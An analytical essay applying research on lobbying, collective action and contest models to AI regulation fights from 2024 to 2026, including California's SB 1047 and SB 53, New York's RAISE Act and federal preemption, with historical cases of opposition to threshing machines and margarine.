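The side with more money often doesn't get the laws it wants. When five political scientists compared opposing sides in 64 Washington policy disputes, the side that spent more on lobbying got its way in 52% of them. Money seems to help more with stopping, weakening or postponing a law than with passing one. AI companies' record since 2024 roughly fits this pattern. California and New York weakened safety bills that most of the companies opposed, and the European Union postponed some of its rules, but Congress has repeatedly failed to override state AI laws.

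### Who wins in Washington

The 52% figure comes from Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues' *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007). They chose 98 policy issues at random, which avoids the bias of studying only famous fights, then interviewed more than 300 people and gathered data on over 1,200 organisations. The side that contributed more to campaigns did no better, winning 47% of the disputes.

One reason is that rich groups often work alongside poor ones. Phone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican Americans, so their coalition had both money and public sympathy. A well-funded campaign also tends to attract well-funded opponents. A rich coalition can lose even when nobody organises against it. Nearly 100 groups opposed the phone tax, and only two members of the House voted to keep it. But Senate leaders had other priorities,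 and the session ended. By the next session, the budget surplus that would have covered the lost revenue was gone.

The result comes from only 64 disputes, so a true rate of 60% could easily have produced it by chance. It also can't show whether lobbying changed any outcome, because groups decide how much to spend based partly on how the fight is going. If a company doubles its budget to fight a popular bill and the bill still passes narrowly, the money looks wasted even if it won over several legislators.

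In later work, the team found a large gap in resources between the two sides on only 19 of the 98 issues. The richer side won six of the seven disputes in which it defended existing policy, and five of the twelve in which it wanted change. Federal lobbying on AI looks more like these 19 issues than like the typical dispute, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone outspend the main safety groups by up to ten to one. The 52% figure may therefore understate how much money matters in AI policy.

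Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts this research with Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's study of more than 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls. In that study, the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted government action much better than public opinion did. The two findings are compatible because Leech and colleagues compared organised groups with each other, whereas Gilens and Page compared them with the general public, most of whom never lobby.

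### Separating cause from correlation

Campaign donations raise a similar problem. A senator who votes with the oil industry may do so because it gave her money, or it may have given her money because she already agreed with it. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the estimates, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

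They then ran their own test on House members' votes from 1978 to 1994, using the scores the US Chamber of Commerce gives members for supporting business. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 in corporate donations was associated with at most two more points on the 100-point scale, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with more than 30. To control for each member's own beliefs, they checked whether the same person voted differently after getting more corporate money, and the effect disappeared. They also used differences in how close members' races were, since candidates in close races need more money whatever their views on business. This method also gave no sign that corporate money bought votes, though it is imperfect because a close race may itself change how someone votes.

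This suggested an answer to a question the economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972: if donations can buy valuable policies, why do companies give so little? Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Only 60% of Fortune 500 companies had a donation committee. The average donation from such committees, including those of unions and other groups, was $1,700, far below the $10,000 limit. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that donations buy little, and that most individual donors give because they care about politics, much as they might give to charity.

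Their study predates super PACs, so it can't show how a threat of $8 million in hostile advertising would affect a legislator. It also measures only votes, so it would miss any effect of money on how hard a legislator works for a bill. One lobbyist told Leech and colleagues about an ally in Congress who voted the way the lobbyist wanted but "did not twist arms", because he hoped to raise money from high-tech companies.

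*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) studied lobbying directly and followed individual policies instead of whole bills. This matters because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed with an energy bill and then became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout.

Kang found 538 energy policies in bills before Congress in 2007 and 2008. Only 45 became law, and 387 never reached the floor of either chamber. Energy companies and their associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those years, but their reports don't break this down by policy. Kang therefore built a model in which each industry keeps spending on a policy until another dollar would bring it no more than a dollar in expected benefit. Using this assumption, Kang estimated the missing amounts and what would have happened without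 lobbying.

On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of the effect. An industry with no opponents would have had to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 percentage points. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to an industry, so that change was worth about $6 million, twice the minimum cost. Kang estimated the average return on lobbying at 137% to 152%.

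Companies can earn high average returns on lobbying and still keep their budgets small, because the next dollar may earn little. The estimates assume that companies know what lobbying achieves, and may be too high if companies overestimate its effect.

The economists Ashwin Rode and Kyle Meng used market prices to work out which companies wanted the Waxman-Markey bill to fail. The bill, a plan to cut US greenhouse gas emissions, passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it. As Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, people could bet on whether the bill would pass, so they could check whether each company's shares rose or fell as the odds changed.

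Rode and Meng found that companies expected to gain from the Waxman–Markey bill spent more on lobbying than those expected to lose, but the expected losers' lobbying was more effective per dollar. Using a model, they estimated that the bill would have had a 55% chance of passing without any lobbying, instead of 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. Each extra dollar achieved less than the one before for companies on both sides, according to emLab, the Californian research group where Meng works.

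The 13-point estimate is far larger than Kang's average, but that average covers hundreds of mostly obscure policies, while Waxman-Markey would have changed the whole economy. The 13-point figure is also a model's estimate for a single bill. Still, it points in the same direction as the results on the 19 lopsided issues. *Informational Lobbying*, an online review of the research, puts 70% confidence in the claim that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for one.

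### When the public is watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper thinks the result depends mainly on how much voters care. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers, which few voters follow. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), he argued that business loses its disproportionate influence as the public becomes more interested in an issue. On technical subjects, politicians rely on companies' expertise and have little reason to fear voters, so companies can settle much of the policy in private, which he calls "quiet politics".

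The US Chamber of Commerce's record fits this argument. The political scientist Mark Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the Chamber took a position and found that it tended to lose unless the public agreed with it, according to the policy journal American Affairs. The Chamber represents companies of every kind, so it lobbies hardest on subjects that unite them, such as health costs and workplace safety. These subjects also unite its opponents and get voters' attention.

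Culpepper returned to the subject in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021). He thought private deals had survived the rise of populism, but that businesses had become more divided and could rely less on politicians' respect for experts. Groups with less money could still win by getting media coverage, though publicity didn't guarantee victory. Swiss business associations helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms, although business lost public votes on immigration and executive pay. Denmark's powerful unions also benefit from private negotiation, as companies do.

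### The fate of AI laws

| Measure | Who lobbied | What changed | How visible the fight was |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms against; safety groups and the actors' union for | Legislators weakened it, then the governor vetoed it | National news |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | OpenAI and Meta against; Anthropic and safety groups for | Became law, without outside audits | Some news coverage |
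| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Technology companies and investors against; safety groups for | Became law after the governor had it weakened | Little during the final talks |
| Federal preemption, 2025–26 | Large AI companies, investors and the White House for; state officials, child-safety and AI safety groups against | Congress has not passed it | National news |
| EU duties for high-risk AI, 2026 | European and US companies for a delay; digital rights groups against | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Little outside Brussels |
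| White House accord, September 2026 | AI companies dealt directly with the administration | Voluntary commitments | Public signing, private talks |
| Three bills in Congress, December 2026 | Safety and consumer groups for binding rules; technology trade groups for a single national rulebook | None is law | National news |

SB 1047 doesn't fit Culpepper's argument well. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Polls suggested most Californians liked it, and newspapers around the world covered the fight. Yet legislators dropped a planned state regulator from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue companies before a disaster, and Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it.

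One explanation is that journalists followed the bill but most voters didn't. Another is that the bill's opponents said it would hurt start-ups and open-source developers, an argument much like the one that worked in Switzerland. The industry also had to persuade only one person to veto the bill, and several prominent Democrats in Congress were urging him to do so. But if supporters of Culpepper's theory can explain every corporate victory by saying that voters weren't paying attention, no case could count against the theory. A fair test would measure public attention before the outcome is known.

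The veto delayed legislation by only a year, but opponents of regulation also won a milder law. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 1047 and one draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but the final law doesn't. Opponents were also divided by then, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

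New York's RAISE Act is a better example of quiet politics. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that legislators replace much of the text with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Technology companies had lobbied her for months, and few voters could have followed the talks. But she may also have wanted the two states' rules to match, or worried about President Trump's order that month attacking state AI laws. Lobbying probably contributed, though there is no way to tell how much.

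The EU's delay has a similar mix of causes. Duties for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and US technology companies wanted looser rules too. But the EU also had a practical reason to wait, because officials were late in producing the technical standards companies needed to comply. The duties for sensitive uses will now start in December 2027, while those for AI in regulated products have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment that postponed the duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. Such apps had caused public outrage, while few people outside the industry follow compliance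 dates.

### Why preemption keeps failing

Preemption is the AI industry's clearest defeat, and research on lobbying helps explain it. Companies that oppose a new federal safety law only have to keep things as they are, but to override state laws they need Congress to act. In the preemption fight, safety groups are defending existing policy.

Supporters of preemption twice tried to attach it to a larger bill, which is how the solar tax credit became law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed that December. Governors, state attorneys general and parents' groups objected loudly to these attempts, which might have worked if nobody had noticed them.

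The industry's defeat on preemption is more striking because it had the White House's support as well as more money. In the team's later work on the 98 issues, the president mattered more than even the wealthiest lobbies. Existing policy typically had an 88% chance of surviving for two years if the administration wasn't trying to change it, but only a 29% chance if it was.

It has since had to ask for less. A House draft from June 2026 would have blocked state AI laws for three years instead of ten (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July some of the same legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of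 state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Technology companies had lost the fight over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

By December, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring approval before a company can release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding safety standards.

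Safety and consumer groups had asked the Senate in September for binding standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies were among the signers of the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). All three bills would leave states that freedom. But the letter followed a summer of alarming AI incidents, and candidates of both parties attacked data centers in an election held between the letter and the bills, so it is impossible to say how much the lobbying contributed.

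### Where money still seems to work

Congress's failure to pass a federal safety law is weak evidence of industry power, because most bills fail whether or not anyone spends money against them. Fewer than one in ten of the energy policies that Kang studied became law. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

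The wording of laws is better evidence. Companies lobbied against parts of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and lawmakers removed or weakened some of those parts before the final decision. This kind of influence depends more on expertise and access than on votes. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that wanted preemption. The companies had the aides' attention, but the bills now before Congress don't include the preemption they wanted.

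Anthropic also tries to shape the wording of laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft federal bill the company circulated to lawmakers might have made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Lawmakers had been reading the draft in private before Politico published it in October, and safety advocates then widely criticised it. Mowshowitz judged it less harshly. The leak gave critics a chance to object before Congress acted on the bill.

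Delay is valuable in an industry that changes this fast. Companies may release several generations of models before the EU's postponed duties begin. A voluntary agreement can also delay a law by making it seem less urgent. Under the White House accord, leading developers must hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Two weeks before the signing, the ARI letter warned that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". But the accord hasn't stopped Congress from considering stricter rules, and it may get auditors into the companies sooner than a law would.

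Keeping a proposal off the agenda may be the most effective use of money and is the hardest to detect. Kang (2015) points out that lobbyists' presence in Washington may deter legislators from proposing certain policies, and a study of bills can't include those that were never written. AI companies have lost some of this power, since Congress is now considering licences for advanced models and even a ban on superintelligence. Money has looked weakest in open fights, such as those over preemption and the competitive races that Leading the Future lost in November.

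If one of the three bills advances, the industry will probably concentrate on details that few voters follow, such as which models the bill covers, who pays the auditors and when the duties begin. One of the three, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but it already delays most of its measures by 18 months.

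## Why would economics predict less money against a technology than for it?

A technology's makers are usually few and each has a lot to gain from favourable rules, while the people it might harm are usually so many that each has little reason to pay for a campaign whose outcome probably won't depend on their contribution. Economists have therefore long expected more money to support a technology than to oppose it. This prediction fits AI lobbying, where seven companies spent about a hundred times as much as three safety groups in 2025, but not the 2026 elections, where the side that wanted safeguards spent more. Other economists base their theory on cases in which the losers were few and powerful, and it explains some of AI's opponents better. Neither theory easily explains why people who own shares in AI companies pay to restrict them.

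### Why large groups don't pay

A law that makes AI safer protects both people who campaigned for it and people who did nothing. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that this makes large groups very hard to organise. If a million people would each gain $100 from a law, a selfish member will give nothing to the campaign and hope that the others pay, which economists call free riding. Since everyone can reason this way, the group may raise nothing even if all its members want the law.

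This gets worse as the group grows. Each member gets a smaller share of the total benefit, so one member or a handful are less likely to gain enough to justify paying for the campaign themselves. Finding the members and getting them to agree also costs more.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to justify paying the whole bill. Somewhat larger groups may also act, because members notice who isn't paying. In a very large, or "latent", group, nobody notices who isn't paying, so members pay only if they get something that non-payers don't, or if someone forces them.

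Most American industries had few enough companies to organise themselves. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The AI industry's election money fits this pattern. Two investors and one married couple gave almost everything that Leading the Future's super PACs had received by July 2026, while many other companies that would have gained from overriding state AI laws gave little or nothing. Olson expected this too, calling it the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

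Olson thought business could also lose. An industry is strongest when it is the only organised group that cares about a question, such as a tax loophole. Business as a whole is another latent group, and it had failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. In a fight that divides the whole country, an industry also faces unions and other large organisations, as AI companies did when they tried to override state laws.

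A large group can still have a lobby if it is already organized for some other purpose. Unions collect dues from members who want better pay, or who must join to keep their jobs, and can spend part of the money on politics. The Teamsters and SAG-AFTRA can therefore fight over AI without asking for donations. Olson listed taxpayers and white-collar workers among the groups that "suffer in silence". Many of the jobs that AI now threatens are white-collar, and most of the people who do them in the United States still have no union.

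### What industries ask governments for

The Chicago economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago economics publication, he took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than consumers.

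Stigler's main example was a limit on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but it would have had to share the cash with every new refinery that opened. An industry with enough political power will therefore try to keep newcomers out. When Stigler wrote, for example, the US airline regulator hadn't allowed a new major carrier since 1938.

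Stigler accepted that voters would reject the oil quotas in a direct vote. But voters choose representatives who decide on hundreds of subjects, and a separate vote on each would be far too expensive. The local ballots on data centers in November 2026 were direct votes of the kind Stigler thought an industry would lose, and opponents of the data centers won 40 of the 41.

Later economists qualified his theory. Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) showed that the money and effort it takes to use politics limit how much even the winning group can gain. A reply that ProMarket published for the original article's fiftieth anniversary goes further and argues that industries usually don't obtain regulation for themselves, and that regulators' beliefs about its effects matter a great deal. That would help explain why people who want to influence AI policy spend so much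 on research and briefings, which could change regulators' beliefs even when the sponsor has no votes to offer.

### A contest between a company and the public

Gordon Tullock, the economist who asked why there is so little money in politics, also helped develop a simple model of contests in which each side spends to win. Luis Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the model's many versions. In the basic one, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a side that spends $3 million against $1 million has a 75% chance of winning.

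Suppose a developer has *W* at stake and spends *D*, while its opponents have *V* at stake and spend *G*. The opponents win with probability *G*/(*G* + *D*). Another dollar raises that probability by *D*/(*G* + *D*)², so they keep spending until an extra dollar brings them only a dollar of expected benefit, which happens when *V* × *D*/(*G* + *D*)² = 1. The developer likewise stops when *W* × *G*/(*G* + *D*)² = 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives *G*/*D* = *V*/*W*, so each side spends in proportion to its stake. The opponents' chance of winning is therefore *V*/(*V* + *W*), and they spend *V*²*W*/(*V* + *W*)².

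Suppose a rule would cost the developer 100 and bring the public 1,000, split equally among 1,000 people. Society as a whole would benefit, since the gain is ten times the loss. But each member of the public has only 1 at stake, and will stop contributing once spending another dollar would bring them less than a dollar in return. Because everyone's dollars add to the same total, the 1,000 people together spend only what one of them would have spent alone.

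| Opponents | Stake they act on | They spend | Developer spends | Chance they win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unorganised public | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1% |
| One donor | 20 | 2.8 | 13.9 | 17% |
| Half-organised public | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Fully organised public | 1,000 | 82.6 | 8.3 | 91% |

The developer spends about 1 to protect 100 when nobody organises against it. A small lobbying budget is therefore poor evidence that a company has little at stake, because the company may just have no serious opponent. A lack of opposition is another possible answer to Tullock's question, besides the idea that political money achieves little.

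Adding one donor with 20 at stake makes the developer spend 14 times as much as before, and the developer still loses one time in six. The donor could be someone with an unusually large personal interest, or someone who values each dollar of benefit to the other 1,000 people at two cents. The rest of the public now pays nothing, but its expected gain rises by about 157. The donor spends 2.8 and ends up ahead by only 0.56, compared with 0.20 for giving nothing, because the developer's response cancels most of the donation's effect.

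The developer's spending peaks when the two sides have equal stakes and falls when the opponents are much stronger, because more spending is then unlikely to help. The two sides in the 2026 elections seem to be becoming more evenly matched, since money for safeguards grew partly in response to industry spending.

These results depend on the rule for who wins. Jack Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), pointed out that success may depend on the difference between the two sides' spending rather than the ratio. Under that rule, a side that spends nothing still has some chance, as a popular cause without a budget does in real politics. It may also take less money to defend a law than to pass one. If each of the donor's dollars counted double for defending an existing law, the donor's chance of winning would be 29% instead of 17%. That may partly explain why the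 campaign against federal preemption has done better than one would expect from its money alone.

The model also assumes that giving a second dollar is as hard as giving the first. That is reasonable for money but not for time. Most people can easily sign a petition or vote, but a tenth evening of knocking on doors is a real sacrifice. Corchón describes work by Eliakim Katz and colleagues, who found that when each additional bit of effort is harder than the last, a larger group can make more effort in total even though each member does less. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray then showed that this can still be true when members have to divide the benefit.

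In the example above, suppose that doubling effort makes it four times as burdensome for both sides. Splitting the public's stake among 1,000 unorganised people would then no longer weaken their side, and they would win 76% of the time instead of 1%. This could explain why the same public that gives very little to AI lobbying groups has beaten data center developers at the ballot box. Olson also noticed that people who never give a political party money still vote for it, because voting takes too little effort to think about. Opponents of a technology should therefore do worst where influence costs money and best where it takes a few minutes from many people.

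### How much would be worth spending?

The contest model estimates what each side will spend, which may be far from the best amount for society. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tried to estimate the best amount to spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Avoiding a 1% chance of death would therefore be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of economic output per American. Jones noted that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

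Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years if nobody spends anything. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The calculation leaves out future generations. On these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

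The 15.8% looks far too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. It would cost about $134,000 per American over ten years to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the sacrifice of only one. With the sacrifice counted every year, the recommended spending would be zero for a 1% risk and about 8% of GDP for a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the survey wasn't limited to the next ten years.

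The online post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) converts Jones's range of 1% to 8% of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States, though the top of the range should be about $2.3 trillion. "OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the title means spending should be more than a thousand times higher. The largest AI safety donors gave about $432 million in 2025, so even 1% of GDP would be about 670 times as much. Also counting what governments and AI companies spend on safety could reduce that ratio a lot.

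But Jones's model can't show that AI safety is underfunded by nearly that much. Its curve was designed for spending in the trillions, and nobody knows whether the first billion dollars, about 0.003% of US GDP, would be more effective than the curve implies. On that curve, the first billion would prevent about 40 expected American deaths at $25 million each, more than the $10 million usually considered worth spending to prevent one. But extinction would kill people everywhere, and worldwide the same billion would prevent about 1,000 expected deaths, at roughly $1 million each. So the spending could be well worth it for humanity but not for the one country that pays for it, and countries, like individuals, can free ride on each other.

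Jones also assumes that AI development goes ahead, so his estimate doesn't show whether a pause would be worth its cost. Most of the money in his model would go to reducing the risk directly rather than to campaigns, but a safety law could make AI companies pay for some of that work. The $10.7 million of identifiable advocacy funding in 2025 could therefore influence far larger sums, which is the main economic argument for giving to advocacy.

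### When the losers are the organised ones

Olson's reasoning can also predict the opposite. If a new technology would bring small gains to millions of customers and ruin a few established companies, the losers are the compact group. Stigler gave the example of butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine. The economic historian Joel Mokyr developed the idea at length in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), which describes how skilled artisans tried to keep out machines that would replace them.

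Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull turned it into a model of voting. An early version, *Choosing Not To Grow* (1992), describes workers who live for three periods and need two of them to learn a technology well enough to manage it. Managers of an old technology want young people to keep joining it because their pay depends on having staff. They therefore vote for a tax high enough to stop anyone from starting a business with newer methods. Young people vote against the tax, as do most older workers without special skills. An economy that begins with too many people trained in old methods can stop growing.

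The published article, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), instead finds long cycles in which successful innovators become the new vested interest and get later technologies banned. Innovation resumes only once they have left the economy. If this is right, AI companies could eventually try to block whatever might replace their models. David Sacks has already raised a similar worry by accusing Anthropic of wanting rules that hurt start-ups.

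In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson pointed out a problem with this theory. Skilled workers and old firms often fought new technologies but seldom stopped a major one. A group powerful enough to block a technology should also be powerful enough to let it in and take a share of the profits, which would often be worth more than blocking it. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore argued that the groups that successfully block a technology are those that would lose political power if it were adopted, because they couldn't count on collecting their share afterwards.

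Suppose a ruling group in Acemoglu and Robinson's model gets 100 from holding power and 10 from an old business. A competitor with a new technology would end the old business, but the group could collect 20 in tax from it while in power. Blocking the competitor would cost 5. If the group is certain to stay in power either way, it gets 120 by allowing the competitor and 105 by blocking it, so it lets the competitor in. But if the group has a 90% chance of keeping power when it blocks the competitor and only a 50% chance when it doesn't, blocking is worth 95 on average and allowing is worth 60, so it blocks. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why landowners in Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways while those in Britain and Germany, who felt more secure, did not.

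A later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002), adds that elites block development only when they face limited political competition and feel their power is threatened. Danger from abroad makes them less likely to block it. Both points suggest that the US government is unlikely to stop AI to protect its own power, since American elections are competitive and many officials fear falling behind China.

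### Who has a lot to lose from AI?

Copyright holders are the clearest case of concentrated losers. The New York Times and the large record labels have enough at stake to pay for their own lawsuits. But they have mostly behaved as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect of losers who keep their power, by taxing the new technology rather than trying to block it. The labels' licensing deals with AI music companies, for example, work like a private tax.

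Truck drivers are closer to the workers in Krusell and Ríos-Rull's model, in which nobody can compensate the losers. A driver's experience loses most of its value if the truck drives itself, and a promise to share the savings would be hard to enforce once drivers had lost their jobs and could no longer strike. That may be why the Teamsters asked for a law that keeps a human in the truck, while writers and actors, whom studios still need, settled for guarantees of consent and pay.

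Residents near a planned data center also have concentrated losses, and in a small town people notice who turns up to oppose it. Most companies whose products AI could replace can buy or license AI themselves, so they may prefer to profit from it rather than fund a campaign against it.

Most of the other possible losses fall on latent groups. Millions of office workers may lose income, but few know whether or when they will, and they don't share an employer or a union. Extinction would be the greatest loss, but it would fall on everyone equally, so nobody has a special financial reason to pay to prevent it. Both theories therefore predict that publishers, unions and neighbours will pay to protect themselves, and that a campaign for a pause will have almost no money.

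Elected officials might be the political losers if they come to think that AI companies are growing more powerful than governments. A licensing fee or a cheaper electricity bill wouldn't remove a legislator's reason to support restriction if it came from that fear. There is little evidence so far that this motive drives AI policy, but it would matter most in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

### Donors who act against their own interest

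Campaigns for a pause do have little money, but some of it comes from people who would lose if the campaigns succeeded. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, gave $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute despite its call for a halt. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have funded candidates who want to regulate their employers. Olson's theory predicts that such people would let others pay, and the theory of losers predicts that they would oppose restrictions.

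Donors' fear for their own lives can't explain much of this giving. For a $10 million gift to be worth it on those grounds to someone who values their life at $10 million, it would have to reduce their risk of death from certainty to zero. A billionaire might value their life at $1 billion, but the gift would still have to cut their risk by a full percentage point, which is a lot to expect from one grant to one institute.

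Olson acknowledged that his theory wasn't sufficient to explain philanthropic lobbies, in which people pay to help someone else. He saw that saying donors buy a feeling of moral worth would make the theory impossible to refute, since any gift could then count as selfish. In a footnote, he suggested that people who expect a utopia think its benefit is practically infinite, so even a tiny share of it, or a tiny increase in its probability, could justify paying. A belief that AI might end humanity could justify donations in the same way, particularly for donors who also value the lives of others and of future generations.

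The contest model needs only a little of this altruism. In the example, a donor who values other people's gains 2% as much as their own behaves as if they had a stake of 20, which is enough to force the developer to take notice. Great wealth helps too, because a billionaire gives up little by donating another million. A few rich people who care slightly about everyone else can turn a latent group into a privileged one. This explains how money for safeguards could rival industry money in one election year, and why it could disappear if a handful of people lost interest.

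By Olson's logic, the donors' financial conflict is also weaker than it looks. Suppose an employee owns $10 million of Anthropic shares and gives $100,000 to a campaign for a pause. If a law would halve the share price and the gift makes that law one in 10,000 more likely, the employee's expected loss on the shares is $500, far less than the gift itself. Other shareholders bear almost all of the expected loss. The shares therefore give an individual employee little reason not to donate, even though shareholders as a group have a great deal to lose.

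That isn't true of the largest owners. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's seven founders, whose shares were worth about $140 billion when the company listed, would lose an expected $7 million. If financial interest matters, founders should be less willing than ordinary staff to fund a pause. The gifts both groups make once they can sell their shares in 2027 will be a good test of this, because thousands of people who own the same kind of shares in very different amounts will be choosing what to support.

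## Who paid to oppose earlier technologies?

Businesses with a competing product paid for much of the best-known opposition to earlier technologies. American dairy farmers won federal taxes on margarine that lasted 64 years, and a natural gas company gave more than $26 million to an environmental group's campaign against coal. But commercial money didn't guarantee success. The coal campaign continued after the gas money ended, and its new main backer had no obvious business reason to oppose coal. The restrictions in these cases range from a label on food to the closure of power plants.

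### Threshing machines

In August 1830, farm workers in the English county of Kent began a wave of riots that spread to 45 counties. Over two years there were more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. The rioters often targeted threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. They were all rural workers or local craftsmen, and had no known outside funders. After the army put down the unrest, a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

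Threshing by hand had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where workers were already restless. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes were otherwise much like the rest, with similar spending on the poor and similar unrest before 1830, but they had fewer machines and then fewer riots. The machines therefore probably caused some of the unrest.

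How many riots the machines caused is less clear. The soil method gives about 6.5 extra riots for each recorded machine, compared with less than 0.4 in a simple comparison. The higher figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine, because the records missed so many. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements, so each recorded machine may represent several actual machines.

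The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land that the poor used for grazing. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive.

The riots may have kept machines out of some places for a while, though English farms eventually mechanised. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* found that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. The published article doesn't repeat this finding, so the evidence for it is weak.

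### Margarine

Margarine reached the United States in the 1870s as a cheap substitute for butter, and within a decade 37 American companies were making it, according to National Geographic. Dairy farmers feared losing sales and lobbied Congress to tax it. The Oleomargarine Act of 1886 set the tax at two cents a pound, about 60 cents in today's money (Lane, 2022, *Stomping the Margarine*).

Manufacturers kept making margarine and dyed it yellow to look like butter. Congress responded in 1902 by raising the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents a pound, or more than $3 today. Many households bought white margarine and coloured it themselves.

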